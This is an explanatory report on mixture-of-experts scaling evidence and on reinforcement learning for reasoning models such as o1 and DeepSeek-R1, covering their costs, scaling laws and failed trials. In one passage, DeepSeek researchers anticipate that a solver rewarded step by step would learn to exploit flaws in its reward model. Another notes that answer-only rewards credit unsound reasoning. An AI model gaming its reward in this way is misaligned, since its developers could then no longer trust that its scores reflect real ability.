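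A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router multiplies the token's numbers by its own table of weights to get one score per expert. The model then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, a method called top-k selection. Suppose there are 64 experts and k is 2, and the highest scores for a token are 2.0 for expert 17 and 1.0 for expert 40. The model usually converts these scores into shares that add up to one, here 0.73 and 0.27, and adds the two experts' outputs in those proportions. The shares also let the router learn. Backpropagation can't send an error signal through the yes-or-no choice of experts, but it can send one through the shares because they vary continuously.

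The table gives the number of weights in one transformer block (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer) that uses 1,000 numbers to represent each token. Each expert is half the size of the ordinary feed-forward layer, so running two experts takes as much computation as running that layer.

| | Ordinary block | 64 experts, 2 used | 128 experts, 2 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
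| Feed-forward weights stored | 8 million | 256 million | 512 million |
| Router weights | none | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Total weights stored | 12 million | 260 million | 516 million |
| Weights used per token | 12 million | 12.06 million | 12.13 million |

With 64 experts, the block stores nearly 22 times as many weights as the ordinary one but does only 0.5% more arithmetic per token. Doubling the number of experts adds another 0.5%. The chips still have to hold all 260 million weights in memory, and each expert learns from only 1/32 of the text.

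That last figure assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly, but routers do not do this without help. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, scores higher, and receives still more, until a few experts process nearly all the tokens. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven assignment to the loss. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, also used a matching procedure that gives each expert roughly the same number of tokens. They reserved space for twice an expert's average share and dropped any excess tokens at random. A dropped token skips that layer and continues unchanged, which does little harm if few tokens are dropped.

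The experts in a mixture-of-experts model do not necessarily specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry. "Mixtral of Experts", the paper on a model described below, reports no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it.

### From vowel sounds to DeepSeek-V3

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixture-of-experts models in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They trained systems of four or eight tiny networks, called experts, to distinguish four similar vowels spoken by 75 people. The systems reached the target accuracy after about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks. Every expert ran on every input, so the design did not yet skip any computation.

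Noam Shazeer and colleagues added top-k selection for language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), placing the experts between LSTM layers. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, but the most informative result was that a small one beat the best published model on a standard language benchmark, after a similar number of passes through the data, with about 6% of the computation per word. Training the small model took 15 hours on 16 Nvidia K40 chips. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is less than 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which would cost under $10 at the speed and price assumed earlier for an H800.

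GShard (2020), Google's 600-billion-parameter translation model, trained in four days on 2,048 of the company's chips and raised the average translation score by 13.5 points over separate baselines for each language. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters gained 6.1 points after more than six weeks on the same number of chips. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) sent each token to a single expert and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. Google reported that a Switch model reached the performance of T5-Base, a small dense model, about seven times faster in training, and that the largest Switch models trained about four times faster than T5-11B.

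Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token, or 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most benchmarks, but did not disclose the training compute. DeepSeek-V3 (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did not train a dense model of equal quality for comparison.

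The evidence for a gain over dense models gets weaker as the models get larger. Shazeer's group could compare many models on a few dozen chips. The cost of training a dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 is hard to justify just to measure the difference, so estimates for large models rely on scaling laws.

### Whether the advantage shrinks or grows

Clark and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained 168 models. The number of parameters each token used ranged from 15 million to 1.3 billion, and the number of experts from 2 to 512. They compared three ways of assigning tokens: the matching procedure described above, a router trained by reward, and a fixed rule based on the token itself. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

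log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

where N is the number of parameters each token uses and E the number of experts. The benefit of adding experts depends on the slope of log L against log E, which is b + c·log N. The fitted b was negative, so more experts lowered the loss. But c was positive, so the benefit shrank as N grew. With the matching procedure, the best of the three, the slope went from −0.035 at 15 million parameters to −0.019 at 1.3 billion. Doubling the number of experts therefore cut the loss by 2.4% in the smallest models and by 1.3% in the largest.

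The slope reaches zero where log N equals −b/c, and beyond that point experts no longer help. Clark and colleagues calculated this cut-off as 937 billion parameters for the matching procedure, 85 billion for the router trained by reward, and 83 billion for the fixed rule. They warned that small errors in the coefficients shift these values by orders of magnitude. For the matching procedure, the rounded coefficients b = −0.108 and c = 0.009 give a cut-off of a trillion, but if c were 0.010 it would be 63 billion.

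At the sizes Clark and colleagues tested, though, experts clearly helped. By their fit, a model with 32 experts that uses 110 million parameters per token matches a dense model of 370 million, a gain of about 3.4x. They recommended experts for any model size they had measured. Their result was a problem only for someone planning a much larger model. A group at Meta had also reported a narrowing gap between expert and dense models.

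All the models in the main study, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 130 billion tokens. That is about 8,700 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and 100 for the largest. A model at the projected cut-off of 937 billion parameters would get a seventh of a token per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply it should get about 20, so the projection describes a model that nobody would train.

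Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the amount of text vary. Working mainly in Warsaw, they trained more than 100 models on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, splitting each full-sized one into G smaller pieces and sending each token to G times as many. In the letters used earlier, their law is

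L = e + (a + g/G^r)/p^m + b/d^n

where p counts all the parameters, used or not, and d is the number of tokens. A dense model follows the same law without the g term.

| | Exponent for model size (m) | Exponent for text (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 0.115 | 0.147 |
| Dense | 0.126 | 0.127 |

The two exponents explain why the studies disagree. If the amount of text stays fixed, the last term never changes, so a larger model improves the loss only through the model-size term. The dense model has the larger exponent in that term and gradually catches up. For a mixture-of-experts model with 64 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense model and G = 16, the published coefficients give a lead in that term of about 0.15 at 100 million parameters per token, 0.09 at a billion and under 0.05 at 10 billion. If the text grows with the model, the last term falls too, and it falls faster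 for the mixture-of-experts model. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the dense model then needs 20 times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts run of 10^20 FLOP, and over 40 times beyond 10^25.

The advantage therefore shrank because the amount of text was assumed to be fixed. Expert size matters less to this question, because the exponents are the same for every value of G. Smaller experts do increase the gain, roughly doubling it at 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the same formula.

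This explanation is incomplete. Krajewski and colleagues say that, at a fixed training length, dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models once both were badly undertrained. But at 130 billion tokens, their formula gives the mixture-of-experts model a constant lead of about 0.3 in the last term, so it reproduces the shrinking advantage but not the reversal. They did not train models in the range where they expect a reversal.

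A side experiment by Clark and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They quadrupled the training text to half a trillion tokens for some of their smallest models, which used 15 million parameters per token. This lowered the dense model's loss by 0.05 and the 512-expert version's by 0.07. Each long run took about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which would now cost roughly $100. They also trained a model that used 7 billion parameters per token, several times larger than any in the main study. It substantially outperformed a dense model of the same size, although its settings differed from those in the main study.

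### Why later estimates range from 2x to 20x

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage*, increasing the amount of training text along with the compute. The advantage of mixtures of experts again grew with scale, but the estimate was lower, at just over 7x for 10^22 FLOP. They then tested the estimate by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts that used 0.855 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, both on the same trillion tokens. The runs took about 3.7 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^21 FLOP respectively, by the usual approximation of six FLOP per token for each parameter used.

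The final training losses differed by less than 0.01. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but the individual results were less even. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the sparse model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. The comparison between these two models is still the best single piece of evidence on the size of the gain, because both were actually trained.

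The 20x figure of Krajewski and colleagues is a projection. Their largest models stored 3.7 billion parameters and used about 86 million per token, so no mixture-of-experts run took much more than 7 × 10^19 FLOP. The 40x figure extends the formula by more than five orders of magnitude. Tian and colleagues give three further reasons for the difference:

- Krajewski and colleagues used the same hyperparameters at every size, while Tian and colleagues tuned them for each compute budget. A poorly tuned dense baseline would inflate the gain.
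- The Polish group's models used a 64th of their experts for each token, and the basic design at Ant Group used a 32nd. Sparser models do more with the same compute, if memory allows.
- The two groups defined expert size differently, so the Ant Group models with the same nominal setting had experts half as large. Tian and colleagues found that making experts ever smaller eventually hurts, whereas Krajewski and colleagues' formula has the loss falling steadily.

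Gundlach and colleagues assumed a flat 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models in their account of algorithmic progress. They took this cautious figure from earlier comparisons, including one on images that found slightly less than 2x. They did not run their own experiment because routing and load balancing make these models hard to implement and measure at small scale. The figure covers models up to 2023, before the newer designs with many small experts. Forethought objects that the gain has since proved larger and grows with compute.

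*Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (Li and colleagues, 2025), which Gundlach and colleagues cite, compares mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same training compute and the same total number of parameters, and hence about the same memory. The usual comparison gives the mixture-of-experts model many times more memory without accounting for it. Li and colleagues found that the mixture-of-experts model still performed better when each token used a moderate share of the parameters, around a fifth. It does less arithmetic per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute, and they showed that repeating old text could substitute for new text. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also treats the chips' memory as a limit and concludes that mixtures of experts "can be memory efficient".

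The estimates therefore measure different things. If memory use is ignored and the experts are small and numerous, the gain at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP is probably between 3x and 10x, and it is smaller if memory use is counted. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds that the design choices interact and that increasing a helpful factor too far can become harmful. Tian and colleagues varied one choice at a time and acknowledge that this can miss such interactions.

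The studies also disagree about how strongly the gain depends on scale. In Krajewski and colleagues' study, the gain rises from 20x to 40x over five orders of magnitude of compute, or about 15% for each tenfold increase. Tian and colleagues' coefficients imply roughly 25%. By comparison, the transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubled with each tenfold increase. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constant rather than its exponent, which would make the gain nearly the same at every size. On present evidence, the gain from mixture-of-experts models depends at most mildly on scale.

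### The engineering that large runs required

All of these studies count FLOP, which leave out much of what makes mixture-of-experts models difficult, most obviously their memory requirements. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes and need at least nine 80-gigabyte H800 chips, while the 37 billion parameters that one token uses would fit on a single chip. Training needs several times more memory because the optimiser also stores values for every parameter.

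When experts are spread over many chips, each token's data must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. Clark and colleagues found that halving the number of experts per token made training and use almost twice as fast, partly because it reduced this communication. Krajewski and colleagues timed one small model on Nvidia A100 chips and got the best result by splitting each expert into 8 pieces. Splitting each into 16 gave a lower loss for the same number of training steps, but the extra routing time outweighed the gain.

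The size of the router can also make a good design perform poorly in a small model. The router's weights grow in proportion to the model's width, while the weights in the experts each token uses grow with the square of the width. Krajewski and colleagues saw performance fall when they divided 64 full-sized experts into 64 pieces each in a model with a width of 256. The router then had about a million weights, twice as many as the experts it chose for each token. At a width of 4,096, the same design would have a router only an eighth the size of the active experts. Their formula gives an optimum of 8 pieces per expert for a run of 3 × 10^18 FLOP and 64 for one of 6 × 10^24, so an expert size chosen in a small test would probably be wrong for a large run.

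Unstable routing is a further difficulty. "Switch Transformers" changes how the starting weights are set to keep training stable. Clark and colleagues found that their reward-trained router was very sensitive to its hyperparameters, and poor choices left some experts overloaded. This happened in models using only 55 million parameters per token, so at least part of the problem can appear in small tests.

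Large runs were therefore needed mostly to work out the engineering. The memory requirement and the router's share of the arithmetic are simple to calculate in advance, but traffic between thousands of chips is much harder to predict. Other developers learned how to manage it from Google's runs with GShard and Switch Transformer. Meta chose a standard dense design for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, saying it would be more stable to train than a mixture of experts.

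### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 and matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while the run for Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, 11 times as many. Josephson used this pair to illustrate how algorithms can make up for scarce hardware. US export rules had kept the H100 from DeepSeek. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, does as much arithmetic per second but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly.

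Most of the elevenfold difference in training hours comes from DeepSeek-V3 needing less computation. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with all 405 billion parameters active, which took about 3.8 × 10^25. Both companies' chips ran at roughly a third of their peak speed for the usual 16-bit number format, so the ratio of hours is almost the same as the ratio of FLOP.

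The 11x difference in compute can't be credited to mixture of experts alone, because the two models differed in other ways, and a dense model trained by DeepSeek might also have needed less compute than Meta's. DeepSeek used a form of attention that compresses the keys and values, trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. It also chose its own training text, and better text can raise benchmark scores without any change to the network. If mixture of experts reduced compute by 7x at this scale, the other differences account for a factor of about 1.6, but if it reduced compute by 2x, they account for a factor of 5.5. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which is closer, because neither company trained the other's design on its own data.

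DeepSeek stated that the hours also exclude earlier research and experiments on designs and data. Even so, at $2 an hour the final run cost about $5.6 million, which is little for a leading model of 2024 but far more than any university group could afford. DeepSeek was short of compute only compared with companies such as Meta.

### Applying the three rules

A researcher following the cut-off rule would have kept the idea in 2017, when a run costing under $10 at today's prices beat the best published model. They would also keep the modern design. Extrapolating back from a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP, using Tian and colleagues' rate of growth, gives a gain of about 2.8x at 10^18 FLOP, the largest scale within Gundlach and colleagues' budget. That is much more than most improvements show in small tests.

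A careless test could still have produced a false negative. Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models train best with much larger batches than dense ones, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. A researcher who reused the dense model's settings would have underestimated the idea. Their sparse model also learned more slowly than the dense one at first and caught up only late in the trillion-token run, so anyone who compared losses after a few billion tokens would have preferred the dense model. Josephson and his co-authors, who studied how ideas depend on scale, lacked the compute to test mixture of experts, so they gathered no evidence on one of their main examples.

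The trend rule is riskier here than in the GPT-3 case. A laboratory planning a model of GPT-3's size in 2022 could have read in Clark and colleagues' study that the advantage shrank with size. For two of the three routing methods, the projected cut-off was well below GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Following the trend would have meant staying with a dense model, or at least choosing the routing method much more carefully. The study measured the trend correctly, but it held the amount of text fixed, and any laboratory building a larger model would have used more text. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size had gone wrong in a similar way, since their small models differed from large ones in more than size. A few more small runs with longer training, costing a few hundred dollars at today's prices, would have corrected the projection.

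The mixture-of-experts idea never failed an affordable test, so discovering it did not require a reserve. A reserve could have funded the engineering at scale, but Google had already done and published much of that work, so later developers did not have to repeat it all.

DeepSeek roughly followed the trend rule. In January 2024 its researchers reported that they had started with 2-billion-parameter models and then trained a 16-billion-parameter one, which matched the dense 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with about 40% of the computation (a 2.5x gain). A preliminary run at 145 billion parameters performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation (a 3.5x gain). In December DeepSeek released the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, which later became the base for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Meta, which had far more chips, did not adopt the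 design until Llama 4 in April 2025.

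## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and described how it had trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning that rewards a worked solution when a program confirms its final answer, and OpenAI also credited large-scale reinforcement learning. Other researchers had tried versions of the method on smaller models for several years, mostly with modest gains.

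### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as a contest problem whose answer is 12, and generates 16 solutions. The solutions differ because the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 12 by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

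DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each solution against the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one solution in 16 is right, it scores about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If eight are right, each right one scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

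The method therefore depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step, and the table also gives the expected number of these that the model solves at least once.

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Questions with a success, out of 32 |
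|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 26.1 |

A researcher can partly make up for a weak model with more attempts. If each attempt has a p = 0.1% chance of being correct, an 81% chance of at least one success takes about 1,700 attempts per question, roughly a hundred times the compute needed at p = 10%. Training below the threshold therefore takes much more compute but is still possible. Each gain in p also makes more questions useful for training, which helps raise p further. Real question sets mix easy and hard problems, so a model with a low average success rate may still learn from the easy ones.

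### Results before the large bet

OpenAI had most of the components of reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family did poorly on it, and a simple extrapolation implied that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. OpenAI therefore sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, checked the final answers, and trained a separate model, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. At test time, the system generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

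Using a verifier to choose among a model's solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It gave no benefit when there were few training problems, and the 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6-billion ones to outperform fine-tuning. At 6 billion parameters, scores fell when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, probably because it rated some wrong ones highly. The checked answers were used to train only the verifier, not the model that wrote the solutions.

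In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the checked answers to train the solver itself. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write a solution to each problem. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. Failed problems add no training data, so the loop stalls when the model stops solving new ones. To avoid this, they gave the model the right answer to each problem it had failed, asked it for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed.

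The model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5% accuracy on adding two numbers of up to five digits, although the original model, given a few examples, had solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. Hints and easier problems can therefore help a model past the threshold. But GPT-2 could not begin to improve even on arithmetic, and Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the starting model must already have some ability to reason.

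STaR's results on grade-school mathematics were less encouraging. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%. Cobbe and colleagues had already reached 20.6% by fine-tuning a model of similar size on solutions written by people, so researchers who had those solutions could reasonably have ignored STaR.

Other work favoured rewarding each step of a solution over checking only the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, compared solution-rating models trained on step-by-step labels with models trained on final-answer labels. Step-by-step labels did better at every amount of data the team tried, from 1 to 200 sampled solutions per problem. The team cautioned that their test set probably exaggerated one weakness of checking final answers, which is that it accepts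 solutions that are right by luck. They used the ratings to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so the result did not settle which reward works better in reinforcement learning.

### A careful comparison in early 2024

The most direct small-scale test came six months before o1. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K. They compared several algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard choice for training on human ratings, and expert iteration, which resembles STaR without the hints. Expert iteration did best in most cases. The table shows its accuracy on test problems with one attempt at each.

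| Starting point | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | 41% | 48% | 48% | 53% |
| Pretrained only, with two examples in the prompt | 5% | 31% | 3% | 40% |

The gains over fine-tuning were 7 and 5 points. Both methods levelled off quickly, expert iteration after two rounds and PPO after about 60,000 sampled solutions, or roughly a day of training. More detailed rewards for intermediate steps gave no extra benefit.

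Havrilla and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to solve new problems by counting those that a model solved at least once in 96 attempts. Expert iteration raised this from 72% to 80% for the smaller model, but stopping the fine-tuning halfway gave 76% without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Havrilla and colleagues attributed this to a lack of exploration, since the models kept writing solutions close to those they had learned from text or from people. The researchers considered new ways of encouraging exploration fundamental to further progress.

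In their results, the gain over fine-tuning shrank from 7 points to 5 as the model grew. Havrilla and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found smaller gains for larger models. But without human solutions, the gain grew from 26 points to 37, and the larger model wrote more varied solutions and improved more from training on them. Two model sizes are too few to trust either trend, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by later standards.

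*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that raised DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. An informed reader in spring 2024 would have expected reinforcement learning to add about five points to a well-trained model. GPT-4 had already scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so using a better model looked like the easier route.

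### How OpenAI's team got its compute

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported a much larger jump. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think about each question. It did not disclose the model's size, the compute or the algorithm, so outsiders could not work out how much the gain had cost.

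TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) is the best public account of how OpenAI's o1 project won its resources. It describes how a small team working on competition mathematics had a breakthrough in 2023 by combining language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation when the model answers. OpenAI took chips and staff from other projects to build o1. Lightman, who was on the team, told TechCrunch that research at OpenAI worked from the bottom up, and that the company backed the project once the researchers had shown their evidence.

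On this account, OpenAI funded the idea in stages, and early results persuaded its leaders to pay for a large run. That is close to the trend rule, though the results were private and few others had a comparable starting model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so even a modest trial there could start from a model much stronger than Llama 2. The account comes from participants describing their own success two years later, and the size of the 2023 experiments remains unpublished, so it is unclear whether a university group could have obtained the same early results.

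### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published far more. The main source is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which the team expanded with details of cost and failed trials for peer review at Nature. They started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained a first model, R1-Zero, without fine-tuning on human solutions, which they suspected would limit exploration. Havrilla and colleagues had seen signs of this when longer fine-tuning left their models with fewer distinct correct solutions.

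R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in total. That is nearly 90 times the number at which PPO peaked in the Llama 2 study. Each solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. The reward depended only on whether the solution reached the right answer and followed the required format.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew steadily longer. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000, so a much shorter run would have missed part of the change in behaviour.

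R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand edited examples of reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 selected responses, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The table compares both models with the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3 and with o1.

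| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (problems solved) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces programming contests (share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7% | 80.4% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |

Memorised answers probably explain little of the gain in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, held after training, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of 15 problems, against 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3. Performance on software repair improved much less. Guo and colleagues attribute this to slow answer checking, which limited how much reinforcement learning they could apply to the task.

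Training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000, about 5% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. This excludes the cost of the base model and of trials on smaller models. A laboratory that already had a strong base model could validate the idea for a few hundred thousand dollars, but training such a model first would cost millions more.

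### The trials that failed

DeepSeek's early experiments could have led it to conclude wrongly that reinforcement learning doesn't improve reasoning, a risk researchers should worry about when they ration compute. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and measured progress on AIME. These models "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements". As their responses grew longer, they tended to repeat themselves and did not reason more accurately. Substantial gains appeared only with a dense model of 32 billion parameters and mixtures of experts of 230 and 671 billion. Guo and colleagues advise researchers to use a large model when testing reinforcement learning from a base model.

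Another of their experiments complicates this advice. They trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, for about 10,000 steps. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Guo and colleagues chose the model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned from the output of reasoning models. The result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model could improve clearly if it began with enough mathematical skill and trained for long enough. With R1-Zero's settings and equally long responses, the run would have cost about $40,000, judging by the number of parameters in use. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the threshold, which depends on how often the model succeeds on the chosen problems.

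The 32-billion-parameter trial also took more compute than its size suggests. A dense model of that size does nearly as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time. The dense model needs far less memory and is simpler to run, but measured in FLOPs the trial was almost full-scale. DeepSeek described its results with a model of about this size as promising enough to scale up with confidence.

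Small models can evidently carry out much of this reasoning when they have examples to copy, but they can't find it by trial and error at a reasonable cost. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, trained only to imitate the 800,000 selected responses (a technique called distillation), scored 72.6%. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. Distillation would have been an excellent cheap test of the idea's value, but it required the output of a large model that nobody had yet trained.

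Guo and colleagues also failed with two methods that earlier papers had favoured. The first was rewarding individual steps, as Lightman's group had recommended for rating solutions. They found it hard to define a step or to judge whether it was right, and they expected the solver to learn to exploit flaws in the model that gave the rewards. The second was tree search, a technique used in DeepMind's Go programs that explores many possible continuations. A text has vastly more possible continuations than a Go position, and they could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

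Hyperparameter choices could also hide the method's value. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, PPO did much worse than GRPO when one setting had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when it was 1.0. PPO also penalises a model at every token for drifting from its starting point, which may discourage long responses. Havrilla and colleagues needed a strong penalty of this kind to keep training from collapsing, so part of the poor exploration they saw may have come from the algorithm. Their model, Llama 2, could also handle no more than about 4,000 tokens at once. R1 used almost 8,800 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition questions, so the small study could not have produced reasoning of that length under any settings.

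### Cheap replications

Within weeks of R1's release, university groups were reproducing parts of it on open models. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero in January 2025 and put the cost at under $30. They trained models to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model with 0.5 billion parameters guessed an answer and stopped, while those with 1.5 billion or more learned to try combinations, check them and revise. Anyone with one good graphics card could have measured this threshold, though on a puzzle far easier than AIME.

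In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Weihao Zeng and colleagues applied the same approach to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of them improved substantially. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model of September 2023 went from about 21% to 75% on GSM8K, far above the 31% and 40% that Havrilla and colleagues had reached from pretrained Llama 2 models. The Mistral model was available before Havrilla's study appeared, so a better starting model and recipe could have given a strong signal in late 2023 for a modest sum. But other fine-tuning methods already brought small models to similar scores on GSM8K, so the signal would have shown that the method worked without showing that it would transform harder mathematics.

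The DeepScaleR project is weaker evidence about what people could have discovered earlier, because it started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from R1's output. Its developers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from about 29% to 43% with 3,800 hours on A100 chips, which they priced at about $4,500.

Starting models had also improved in general. Guo and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, which gave the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3 may have unintentionally acquired some skill from them. The small replications therefore support only the narrow conclusion that a small test was enough by 2025, because years of expensive pretraining and data work had moved small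 open models over the threshold on suitable problems.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many reported gains shrank or vanished under a consistent evaluation. Results on small models changed a great deal with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

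*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points when the model was rewarded at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often did nothing for models from other families, such as Llama 3, so training had apparently brought out habits that Qwen already had. Another group found that the same Qwen model could complete more than half of these test questions word for word from their first 60%, so it had probably seen them in pretraining. A researcher who used this model and this test could have gotten a false positive, mistaking a worthless reward for a good one.

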